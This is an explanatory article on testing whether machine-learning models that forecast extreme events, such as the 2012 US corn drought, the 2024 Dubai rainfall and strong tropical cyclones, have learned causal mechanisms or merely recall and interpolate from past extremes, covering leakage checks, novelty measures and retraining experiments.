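# Testing whether a model that predicts extreme events has learned their mechanism or interpolates from past extremes

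## What counts as learning the mechanism of an extreme event

Machine-learning models now forecast weather, river flow and crop yields. A programmer writes the equations of air motion or plant growth into a physical simulation, whereas a machine-learning model adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a record of past cases. Extreme events, those far outside what a place normally experiences, are hard for these models to predict because the record contains few or no examples. When a model does predict an extreme well, it may have learned how the outcome depends on the conditions that cause it, or it may have reproduced or blended past events that looked similar. The difference matters because the next event may be stronger than any in the record.

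In 2012, for example, the average US corn yield fell to 123.4 bushels per acre from 147.2 the year before, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Crop Production Down in 2012 Due to Drought, USDA Reports* (2013). Drought and high temperatures caused the drop, and the USDA Economic Research Service's *Drought and heat in 2012 lowered U.S. corn yields* (2013) singled out an extremely dry June. Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, fitted several models to earlier harvests and used them to predict the 2012 yield of each Midwestern county. A neural network called VITA accounted for 56% of the variation between counties, although the weather of 2012 lay outside the range of the earlier years. Anyone who wants to rely on VITA in the next drought needs to know how it made those predictions.

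### Driver, outcome and training range

In this example, heat and dryness are the driver, the input that causes the anomaly, and county yield is the outcome. The training range is the span of driver and outcome values in the training data, the past cases used to fit the model.

Memorisation means predicting an event correctly only because that event, or a near copy, was in the training data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turned this idea into a measurement for networks that label images. For one training case, it is a difference between two probabilities:

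memorisation = P(correct on the case, with the case in training) − P(correct on the case, with the case removed)

If 95 of 100 networks label a picture correctly when the training data include it, and 20 of 100 do when the data omit it, the memorisation score is 0.75. For a quantity such as yield, "correct" would have to mean "within some tolerance".

Researchers use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in different ways. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) apply a geometric test. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the region that weighted averages of training cases can reach. They argue that this almost never happens with more than 100 input quantities. The claim is plausible because a new high or low in even one quantity puts a case outside the hull. If 40 past years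 and one new year are interchangeable, the new year has a 2 in 41 chance of setting a record high or low in any one quantity. With 16 independent quantities, the chance of at least one record is about 55%, and with 100 it exceeds 99%. By the geometric test, a forecast for an ordinary year is therefore usually an extrapolation when it uses many inputs.

A reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), accepts the geometry but not the conclusion. Real data vary in far fewer independent ways than they have inputs, and a network may still be interpolating within that smaller space. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right. In practice, the question of whether an extreme event lies outside the data is too vague unless it specifies a quantity. Here, interpolation means predicting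 by averaging or blending between training cases. Extrapolation means predicting for inputs or outcomes beyond those in the training data, and the input that matters most is the driver.

A structured response is a learned relation between driver and outcome that keeps the right sign, size and timing when the driver takes values absent from the training data. For corn, predicted yield must fall as drought deepens, by about the right number of bushels, and because of dryness in the weeks when the crop is vulnerable.

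### How the models produce a number

A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits, then predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each group. Suppose a tree separates counties with more than ten very hot days from the rest, then divides the hot counties by whether June was dry. If the training cases with many hot days and a dry June averaged 100 bushels per acre, the tree predicts 100 for every new county in that group, whether it had 11 hot days or 50.

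A random forest grows many such trees on varied samples of the data and averages their answers. For *M* trees the prediction is

f(x) = [T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x)] / M

Gradient-boosted trees work in sequence instead. The first tree makes a rough prediction, each later tree fits the errors that remain, and the model adds a fraction of each correction to the running total. Gupta and colleagues used 200 trees in their forest and 500 in their boosted model, which added 5% of each correction. Both tree ensembles build their predictions from averages of past outcomes, which limits how far the predictions can go beyond those outcomes.

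A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant together, and passes the sum through a simple bend, the activation function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. The results feed another layer of the same kind, and so on to the output. A toy network with a single ReLU unit might compute

yield = 160 − 2 × max(0, hot days − 10)

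The model predicts 160 bushels for ten hot days or fewer, 120 for 30, and 80 for 50, even if no county in the training data had 50. With many units, the output is a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Training tilts the pieces and moves the joins until the surface lies close to the data.

Once one of these models has thousands of splits or weights, it is hard to tell why it made a prediction. A feature attribution method divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The best-known one, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each input gets its average contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. Suppose a model predicts 150 bushels for a normal season, 130 with heat alone, 140 with dryness alone and 110 with both. Heat lowers the prediction by 20 bushels when added alone and by 30 when dryness is already included, so its share is −25. Dryness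 lowers it by 10 or 20, so its share is −15. The shares add up to the full drop of 40 bushels. They describe how the model calculates its prediction, which may not be how heat and dryness affect corn.

Climate scientists use "attribution" to mean extreme event attribution rather than feature attribution. Extreme event attribution measures how far human influence changed the likelihood of an event (Camps-Valls, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2024, *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding*). Scientists simulate the world as it is and a hypothetical world without human emissions, then compare the event's probability in the two. Such a study might find that warming made the 2012 drought more likely, while a feature attribution might find that a yield model's forecast for 2012 rested mainly on dry air, and neither result implies the other.

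### Four explanations of a good prediction

The simplest explanation of a good forecast is recall, meaning that the training data contained the event, or one so similar that the model reproduced the stored outcome. Gupta and colleagues kept the 2012 yields out of VITA's training, but the first training stage used weather records from 1984 to 2022, which included the weather of the 2012 drought.

A model may also average over analogues, past cases that closely resemble the event under test. The Corn Belt had bad years before 2012, including 1988, and averaging those harvests gives a low yield for any season that looks similar. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case from weather forecasting. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34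 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, machine-learning models timed the front better than the operational physical models, which moved it too slowly. The meteorologists who studied the event suspect that the machine-learning models had simply learned how fast fronts usually travel. Those models did not reproduce the front's extreme sharpness, which was the unprecedented part.

A model can also succeed by smoothly continuing a local trend, as the toy network above does. The model fits a slope near the edge of its training range and extends it past that edge. If each additional hot day reduced the yield by two bushels in past seasons, the model also subtracts two bushels for each hot day beyond the record.

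The fourth explanation is a structured response. All four explanations can give the same forecast on the day of the event, so the evaluator has to change something and see how the forecast responds. Three especially useful changes are removing the event from the training data and refitting the model, strengthening the event's driver, and altering an input that does not affect the outcome.

| Explanation | Event removed from training | Driver strengthened | Irrelevant input changed |
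|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Forecast of the event falls back towards an ordinary value | No orderly change, since no stored case matches | Large change possible if the input helped to identify the stored case |
| Averaging over analogues | Some loss of accuracy; severe loss if the close analogues go too | Forecast levels off near the worst past outcomes | Change if the input affects which past cases count as similar |
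| Continuation of a trend | Little change if the remaining cases fix the same slope | Forecast keeps moving at a constant rate, whatever the real outcome does | Change if a chance correlation in training gave the input a slope |
| Structured response | Little change if the remaining cases still reveal the relation | Forecast follows the real response, including its bends and thresholds | No change |

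No single column is enough to tell recall, trend continuation and a structured response apart. Removing the event from the training data can reveal recall, but it cannot distinguish trend continuation from a structured response. A bad result after removal is also ambiguous. If the deleted cases were the only ones in which the crop crossed a damage threshold, the new model could not have learned about the threshold, so its failure does not prove that the original model was recalling the event. Strengthening the driver distinguishes a trend from a structured response only where the true response curve bends.

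### Right beyond the data without the reason

A model can correctly predict conditions that its training data never contained just by continuing a trend, although many people would take such success as proof of understanding. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied trend continuation in basic ReLU networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Outside the training data, the predictions quickly settled into a straight line along any direction away from the origin, and linear fits to them had an R² above 0.99 every time. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they continued linear functions correctly, provided that the training data covered enough directions.

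Corn yields show how much a model's extrapolation depends on where its training data stop. Schlenker and Roberts (2009), in *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, found that yields rise with temperature up to 29 °C and that hotter conditions do great harm. They describe the rise as roughly linear and the decline above the threshold as significantly steeper. A network that extrapolates linearly from data ending at 29 °C would predict a better harvest at 33 °C, when yields actually fall. A second network that also extrapolates linearly, but has plenty of data up to 33 °C, would fit the downward slope and predict a loss at 36 °C that may be quite accurate. This accuracy depends on the damage continuing at the same rate, and the network would miss any further steepening of losses at higher temperatures.

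In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as a gap between accurate and exact. A network made of straight line segments can closely follow the curve *y* = *x*² inside its data. If the segments are one unit wide and join points on the curve, the largest error is a quarter of a unit. Beyond the last data point, there are no more fitted segments, and a line that leaves the curve there with the correct slope is off by 1 after one unit and by 9 after three. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training data only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data.

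That is stricter than most users need. A straight line that stays accurate to within a few bushels for two degrees past the record is useful, if someone has checked it over that range. But a correct forecast just past the record is weak evidence that a model has learned the mechanism, because almost any smooth curve is close to straight over a short enough distance. A model that has learned only the slope will look as good there as one that has learned the cause.

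### Why a good average score does not help

Developers usually report accuracy as an average over all test cases, and rare cases have little effect on that average. Suppose two crop yield models each make 1,000 county forecasts, of which 10 fall in a severe drought. Model A is off by 10 bushels per acre in ordinary cases and by 60, about half the crop, in the drought. Model B is off by 12 in ordinary cases and by 20 in the drought.

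- Model A: (990 × 10 + 10 × 60) / 1,000 = 10.5
- Model B: (990 × 12 + 10 × 20) / 1,000 = 12.1

Model A has the lower average error, even though its error is three times as large in droughts, where accuracy matters most. Squaring the errors before averaging gives big misses more weight, but A still ranks first, with a root-mean-square error of 11.6 against 12.1 for B. Even perfect drought forecasts would lower A's average error only from 10.5 to 9.9.

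Real evaluations show the same gap. The yield models in *Coupling Machine Learning and Crop Modeling Improves Crop Yield Prediction* (2020) were less accurate when tested on 2012 alone than on the average-to-wet years 2017 and 2018. In weather forecasting, Messori and colleagues note that GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, beat the leading European physical model on 90% of 1,380 targets. Those scores are averages over the globe and all available days. In the largest test confined to record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physical model outperformed GraphCast and two similar systems. This result does not establish that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026), which evaluates forecasts that give probabilities instead of a single value, disputes that claim. No one could have told from the headline average which of these results to expect.

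Scoring the extremes separately is a clear improvement, but a low error on an extreme event doesn't show that the model has learned its mechanism. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasts of the tropical cyclone Meari whose errors differed by at most 10% on each of 15 weather fields. The two forecasts were 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale for how well a forecast reproduces the physical relations among wind, temperature and moisture.

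*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks on a simulated layer of fluid heated from below. All four forecast the flow with low error. The researchers then compared each network's sensitivity, the change in its forecast per small change in an input, with the true sensitivity from the physical equations. The second most accurate forecaster matched the true pattern no better than the least accurate one.

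### How far a verdict reaches

The four explanations are harder to tell apart in a trained model than in theory. Recall can overlap with averaging over analogues, because a network can memorise a rare example and then use it to predict a new one that resembles it. Feldman and Zhang found this in experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 1,462 test images, the networks were markedly more accurate because they had memorised training images of the same class. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had this effect, and it usually looked similar to the test image.

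There is also no sharp line between relying on analogues and structured response. In 2024 Dubai had roughly twice the highest rainfall in the region's training data, and two machine-learning models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report other researchers' explanation that the training data held dynamically similar storms from other parts of the world. Using those storms could be called borrowing from analogues, but a model that correctly applies a relation from one region to another has learned something more general than a list of local events. For this reason, Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree and points out that one system can hold both memorised cases and relations that generalise.

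A definition of "mechanism" also has to settle how much of the physics a model must reproduce. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of the weather model Pangu-Weather that step forward by different intervals. The version with 24-hour steps gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, yet it lacked the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances that physical theory predicts for the atmosphere. The version with one-hour steps came closer to that behaviour but was skilful for only 2.0 days. If learning the mechanism meant imitating the atmosphere in every respect, the 24-hour version would fail despite its better forecasts, and the one-hour version would come closer to passing. A structured response is a weaker requirement, under which the outcome has to change correctly when a particular driver changes.

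A conclusion about whether a model has learned a mechanism has to name the driver tested and the range of values tested. For example, an evaluator might establish that a crop yield model lowers its forecast by about the right amount as the air gets drier, and responds to dryness in the right weeks of the season, up to a dryness 20% above the highest in its training data. The same model could still respond wrongly to heat or to even drier air, and its forecast for one famous drought could come from memorized training data.

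## Checking that the test event is new to the model

A good forecast of an extreme event is weak evidence that a model has learned the mechanism if its developers used that event to build it. An evaluator therefore needs a full list of the data used to build the model, which often extend beyond the training period given in its documentation. The evaluator then needs to measure how much the event differs from everything on that list.

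### Listing the data behind the model

Leakage occurs when a model receives information about the test event that it would not have in real use. It can start in pretraining, when a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset before developers train it on the outcome of interest. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) predicted outages on the US East Coast between 2018 and 2023. Some of their models took inputs from Prithvi WxC, a general weather model from NASA and IBM that was pretrained on global weather data for 1980 to 2023. Those data include every storm in the test, so the storms were not new to Prithvi WxC, although it could not have learned the damage because the data contain no outages. VITA's first training stage overlapped with the 2012 drought in the same way.

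Fine-tuning, a later round of training on more specialised data, can extend the period covered by a model's training data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) first trained its machine-learning model, AIFS, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. ECMWF then fine-tuned AIFS on the real-time estimates of the atmosphere that start its daily forecasts. Anyone who tests AIFS on a storm in 2024 therefore needs to know when the fine-tuning data end.

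Information about the test event can also reach the model through the way cases are split between training and testing. Essus and colleagues used 28 dates with widespread outages, each covering many counties. If a random split assigns 80% of the cases to training, most counties hit by any given storm end up in the training set. The chance that a test county's five nearest neighbours are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so the model can almost always estimate the county's damage from a neighbour's. When the researchers held out one whole event at a time, accuracy fell substantially and the models often failed to beat a simple baseline. Weather also persists over time, so a split by date needs a gap between the training and test periods. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) trains on data up to 2009, leaves 2010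 unused and tests on 2011.

Data preparation can leak information about the test event into the model even when the training and test data are split correctly. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) scaled outages by the number of housing units in each county, taken from an earlier survey. They did not divide by the county's largest outage in the study period because in many counties that outage happened in 2024, the test year. Averages and standard deviations need the same care, and *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) computes them from the training data alone.

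Developers also select which inputs to keep. If they rank inputs by how well each one tracks the outcome across the whole dataset, the test event influences which inputs are used to predict it. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) cites an analysis of 69 studies on classifying attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which found this mistake in at least 15.9% of them. An evaluator can check for it by shuffling the outcomes at random and rerunning the whole procedure, including the selection of inputs. Accuracy above chance on the shuffled outcomes is a warning sign, according to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026).

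Tuning also leaks information about the test event. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, each with an independent 10% chance of getting one famous storm right by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, and if the team publishes that version, its success on the storm is very weak evidence of skill. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) therefore asks developers to report which years they used to select models and how many models they considered. It also warns that a second dataset for the same years, such as rain gauges in place of a reanalysis, is unlikely to be independent. It counts only real-time forecasts and years after the end of training as fully out of sample.

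The last items to check are the inputs on the day of the forecast. Golkar and colleagues used soil moisture, rainfall and other land conditions, which analysts often summarise over a rolling window of days. If the window ends on the day of the storm, a seven-day rainfall total for a forecast issued five days ahead includes five days of weather that had not yet happened. This error, which triggers no software warning, inflated the skill of the land inputs by 42 to 53% and wrongly made them look more useful than the weather forecast at long lead times.

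A weather forecast can also benefit from hindsight through its initial conditions, the state of the atmosphere from which it starts. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) acknowledges this benefit in its own starting states, which come from the ERA5 reanalysis. A reanalysis can use observations that a forecaster would not have had in time. These observations do not help a model recall the event, but they can make its forecast look better than it would have been on the day.

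### Three ways an event can be new

An event that passes this audit may still closely resemble a case in the training data. An event can be new because its outcome lies outside the training range, as when a county's yield is lower than in any earlier year, or because its driver does, as in the hottest July on record. It can also be new because it combines inputs that are each within the training range but don't occur together in the training data.

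A record outcome doesn't require a record driver value, and a record driver value doesn't always produce a record outcome. A moderate drought in the most vulnerable weeks can produce a record-low yield, and an irrigated county can have a normal yield after a record-hot summer. The evaluator should record each kind of novelty separately. A new driver value tests whether the learned response remains correct outside the range of the training data, while a new combination of values tests whether the model has learned how the drivers interact.

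A range check is enough for a single outcome or driver. The evaluator compares the value with the training minimum and maximum for the same place and time of year, because 25 °C is normal in the Midwest in July but extraordinary in January.

For combinations, the evaluator needs a distance that accounts for how the inputs usually vary together. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. With two inputs, *z*₁ and *z*₂, both in standard deviations from their training averages, and a correlation of ρ between them, it is

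D = √[(z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

Suppose hot seasons are usually dry, with a correlation of 0.8 between heat and dryness. A season that is 1.5 standard deviations hotter and 1.5 drier than average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6 from the average season. A season that is equally hot but 1.5 standard deviations wetter than average has a distance of 4.7. Checking the ranges of heat and wetness separately would not flag the hot, wet season, even though the training data may contain no seasons like it.

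The same formula gives the distance between the event and any single training case if *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the differences between the two. The evaluator finds the nearest training case and checks whether its distance from the event is unusually large. A fair comparison is the distance from each training year to its nearest neighbour in another year. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applies a related check to storms produced by an AI model. It plots each generated storm's distance to the nearest training storm against its similarity to a separate set of real storms, which helps distinguish realistic new storms from copies.

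A model's error can depend far more on how much the test climate differs from the training climate than on the amount of training data. *Less is more* (2026) examined models that add local detail to coarse maps of heat. Across 112 pairings of a model with a month outside its training data, the distance between that month's climate and the training climate explained 90% of the variation in error, while the number of training months explained 7%. Adding a second July to a model trained on one July left its error for January at almost 27 °C. However, January and July are much further apart than a record heatwave and an ordinary one, so these figures do not show how quickly errors grow just beyond a record.

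### How far beyond the record

Three degrees above the old record is a small step in a place with very variable summers and a huge one where summers hardly differ. Record depth corrects for this:

d = (x − r) / s

Here *x* is the new value and *r* is the previous record for that place and calendar month. In *Beyond the record*, *s* is the standard deviation of the monthly maxima, one per historical year. For cold records, *r* is the previous minimum, *s* is the standard deviation of the monthly minima, and the sign changes so that a colder record still has a larger *d*.

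Suppose the highest July temperature in a grid cell, one square of the weather map, was 38.0 °C between 1979 and 2021, and the 43 July maxima have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If the temperature reaches 41.0 °C in July 2022, the record depth is (41.0 − 38.0) / 1.5 = 2. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, the same temperature would have a depth of only 1. Over land in 2022, *Beyond the record* counted 5,129 cases of record heat, where a case is one grid cell at one time, and only 28 of them had a depth above 2.

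The record *r* usually comes from a fixed historical period, which may not match the model's training period. Three of the AI systems in *Beyond the record* have training data that end in different years. The table applies their real cut-offs to the invented grid cell, where new July records were set in 2019 and 2021.

| Model | Last training year | Highest July value in training | Depth of 41.0 °C beyond training |
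|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 2021 | 38.0 °C | 2.0 |
| U-Cast | 2019 | 37.4 °C | 2.4 |
| GenCast-mini | 2018 | 36.5 °C | 3.0 |

The same event is 4.5 °C beyond GenCast-mini's local training data but only 3 °C beyond WeatherNext 2's, so a ranking of the three models on this event would partly reflect when their training data end. The evaluator should calculate *r* separately for each model, using its own training years. Warming makes this more important for heat, because recent years supply many of the records. The original GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were trained on data from 1979 to 2017, and *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) notes that the later periods it uses to test AI models are warmer than their training climates.

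### Analogues elsewhere: the Dubai storm

Record depth measures how far an event exceeds the previous record in one place, but a global model trains on data from everywhere, so it may have seen similar events elsewhere. For example, the storm of 16 April 2024 flooded Dubai with far more rain than the area's previous record. In ERA5, a 100 by 100 km area around the city received an average of 60 mm in 12 hours, against a previous maximum of 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead.

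The storm was new in its outcome and in its combination of drivers. The southerly wind and the humidity at about 1.5 km above the ground were high for Dubai, but each had occurred there before. Together they carried far more moisture northwards than in any earlier case in the region.

GraphCast could have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or it could have learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. To look for such analogues, they used an algorithm to track low-pressure systems between 20° and 50° N in ERA5 and discarded any within 500 km of a tropical cyclone. They kept storms between November and April with more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours near the centre. Many storms met these criteria, and on average their winds and rain looked much like those of the Dubai storm.

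A search with a different scope can give the opposite impression. Faranda, Pons and colleagues (2024), in *2024/04/16 Dubai Floods*, compared the rain that similar depressions brought to the United Arab Emirates in the past and present, and called the storm "a largely unique event". Both descriptions can be right because a storm that is nearly unique over the Emirates may be fairly common across the hemisphere.

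The existence of analogues does not prove that GraphCast used them, so Sun and colleagues altered the data. They capped rainfall in the similar storms outside the Dubai region at 30 mm per 12 hours, left the local data unchanged, and fine-tuned GraphCast on the result. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, though it still predicted the wind and pressure pattern well and its global accuracy barely changed. This is good evidence that rainfall in distant storms affects the Dubai forecast. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data still contained many similar storms with their rain capped at 30 mm, and the model could have learned that cap and applied it to Dubai.

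A poor forecast does not prove that an event was new to the model, as other forecasts in the study show. FuXi, another machine-learning model, predicted less than 33 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The local record was the same for both forecasts, so it alone cannot explain the lower one. Sun and colleagues attribute the low forecast mainly to FuXi's tendency to smooth out small features at longer lead times. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead for five storms that brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, although its training data included a similar kind of storm with 126 mm.

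An analogue has to share the event's dynamics as well as its values. In a separate experiment on tropical cyclones, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that mid-latitude storms with equally low pressures did not make up for the tropical storms missing from the training data. A weather pattern can also be unfamiliar to a model without breaking any record. Messori and colleagues describe a model that forecast Eurasian cold spells three to four weeks ahead but was less skilful for a circulation pattern with few analogues in its training data.

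### What the convex hull leaves of "interpolation"

These checks use a handful of chosen quantities. It might seem more rigorous to apply the convex-hull test to all the inputs at once, but then nearly every case falls outside. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem on how much data it would take to change that, for points scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of *N* earlier points if

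N < 2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly inside if *N* is larger. The threshold is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. GraphCast's training period contains about 57,000 six-hourly weather states, while a single map on its grid has more than a million values. With so many more inputs than cases, the test is "ultimately useless", according to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020).

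Checking whether a new point lies inside the hull of the training data remains a poor test even if real data vary in far fewer ways than they have inputs. Balestriero and colleagues show this with points along a single winding curve. One number is enough to locate any point on the curve, but the amount of data needed to enclose a new point still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bends through. They also tested the internal representation of an image network. When they used 10 of its 512 values, at least 90% of new images fell inside the hull for each of three image collections. When they used 30, no more than 14% did for any collection, and for one collection none did.

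Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) write in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models "essentially interpolate" between historical weather patterns. This is almost certainly false in the geometric sense of interpolation. It could still be true if it means that the models calculate by blending past cases, but that claim needs evidence from the models' behaviour. The phrase "interpolation regime" adds to the confusion, because it only means that a model fits its training data with no error.

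An evaluator can still use a narrower definition, such as whether one named driver is outside its training range, or apply the hull test to two or three drivers that matter physically. The distance from the hull is also informative, even when knowing whether the event lies inside or outside is not. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that the test images in a standard photo collection lie outside the training hull, but not very far outside.

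All of these describe where the event lies relative to the training data. That position cannot establish whether the model interpolates in the sense of averaging or blending training cases. A tree ensemble averages past outcomes even when the driver is far beyond its training range, and a model with a structured response may use that response even when the driver is well inside the range.

### Errors that distort novelty

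Using monthly records can make an event look newer than it is, because each place has twelve chances a year to break one. After 43 years of a stable climate, the chance that the next year sets a new all-time high at a given place is 1 in 44, or 2.3%. The chance that it sets a high for at least one calendar month is about 24%, if the months are independent. Counting neighbouring grid cells separately also inflates the number of records. Zhang and colleagues found 162,751 cases of record heat over land in 2020, but they point out that one heatwave can appear in many cells.

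Mixing datasets can create false records. *Beyond the record* compared the weather of 2022 with historical ERA5 records, first using ERA5 for 2022 and then ECMWF's operational data. With the operational data, seven times as many grid cells had a heat record deeper than 2. Most of the difference came from systematic offsets between the datasets. Over tropical oceans, for example, the operational maxima were about one standard deviation warmer.

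Other mistakes make an event look less new than it is. If the evaluator includes the event's own year when calculating *r*, the event's depth can never exceed zero. Removing a warming trend can also make a hot test year look milder, if the evaluator fits the trend to the whole record instead of to the training years alone. *Setting the Standard* (2025) shows that fitting it to the whole record makes the detrended temperatures for 2011 to 2024 much cooler.

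Averaging over a large area hides local peaks. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm in 24 hours at Dubai Airport and 259.5 mm at the wettest station in the country, far more than the 60 mm in 12 hours that ERA5 gives for the area around the city. The ERA5 value is the right one for judging how far a model trained on ERA5 had to go beyond its training data, but a model can forecast that 60 mm average well without forecasting the flood at the airport.

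Two-dimensional maps of complex data are also misleading, because they can make a new event appear to lie among past ones. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common mapping methods to the corners of high-dimensional cubes. No corner lies inside the convex hull of the others, yet many appeared surrounded on the maps. An event in the middle of such a map may be far from every training case, so the evaluator should calculate distances using the original variables.

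## Retraining the model without the extremes

An evaluator who can retrain a model can delete the extremes from the training data, fit the model again, and see whether it still predicts them. The deleted extremes are then new to the model, so the evaluator does not have to wait for a new event. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, and two groups of hydrologists have done it with floods. The cyclone model failed, while the flood models did fairly well. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group removed.

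### Choosing what to remove

The evaluator should delete the whole event from the training data, meaning every day and every place it affected, not just its peak. The second-hottest day of a heatwave, or a neighboring county's harvest in the same drought, carries nearly the same information as the peak.

The deletion must also include any time steps that the model processes together with the event. FourCastNet, the weather model in the cyclone study, predicts in six-hour steps, and the last stage of its training compares two successive predictions with the data. A training case that starts 12 hours before a strong cyclone would therefore still contain the cyclone as a target, so Sun and colleagues also removed the two preceding weather states.

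River models need wider gaps between training and test periods because many use a full year of weather to predict one day's flow. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, left gaps of 365 days. They had 18,054 years of data from 531 US river basins. They used 3,429 of those years for testing and excluded 5,136 for the gaps, which left 9,489, about half, for training.

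How many similar events to delete depends on which explanation the evaluator wants to rule out.

| Deleted from training | If the skill survives, it did not depend on | What could still explain the skill |
|---|---|---|
| The test event alone | Recall of that event | Similar events, nearby or elsewhere |
| All equally strong events in the region | Strong local analogues | Strong events in other regions |
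| All equally strong events everywhere | Any event of that strength | A trend continued from weaker events, or a structured response |

The threshold above which events are removed from training sets how far the model has to extrapolate. If it is high, the strongest remaining events are almost as extreme as the test events, so success is only weak evidence that the model has learned the mechanism. If it is low, the training data may no longer contain the process that produces extremes, and the model could fail because it had no chance to learn it. Repeating the experiment at several thresholds shows how quickly skill declines as the gap between training and test events grows, which is much more informative than a single pass or fail.

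Removing extreme outcomes from the training data can still leave extreme values of the driver. If the evaluator deletes every year with a large flood, for example, the data may still include a cloudburst that fell on dry soil and caused no flood. The model then has examples of extreme rain, but none of the large floods that such rain can cause.

### Random seeds and a matched control

Two networks trained on identical data give different forecasts because training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. The evaluator therefore has to train several networks on each version of the data. If the errors of single networks have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the average errors of two groups of *n* networks has a standard error of

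s × √(2/n)

With five seeds per group, the standard error of the difference in mean skill is 0.63*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of skill across seeds. A loss of skill smaller than two standard errors, about 1.3*s*, could easily be chance. Testing each network on thousands of forecasts does not remove this uncertainty, because all the forecasts from one network share its seed.

Deleting the extremes also shrinks the training set, which can hurt a model regardless of what the deleted cases contained. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with the highest memorisation scores, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The comparison with random removal shows that the first drop was mostly due to having less data.

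The evaluator therefore needs a control model, trained on a dataset that keeps all the extremes but omits an equal amount of ordinary data. The omitted data should come from the same seasons as the data deleted with the extremes. Strong cyclones occur mostly in certain months, so deleting them also removes ordinary weather from those months. To measure the effect of losing the extremes, the evaluator compares the model trained without them to this control rather than to the original model.

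### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

FourCastNet, which dates from 2022, forecasts 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and uses each forecast as the input for the next. Sun and colleagues made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- **Full** contains all the data.
- **noTC** omits every global weather state in which the sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this limit corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. The rule removed 25% of the data.
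- **Rand** omits the same amount of data, chosen at random with the same seasonal pattern, but keeps all the strong cyclones.
- **noWP** and **noNA** omit strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific and only in the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained five networks from scratch on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, as it did for all 20. More storms reached Category 5 in reality, but a model trained on ERA5 can only learn the pressures in ERA5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states. Some forecasts began a day before the storm's pressure fell to 988 hPa, and others a day after.

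All the test storms came after the training period, so even the Full networks could not have memorized them. The experiment tests whether good forecasts of Category 5 storms depend on having other strong cyclones in the training data.

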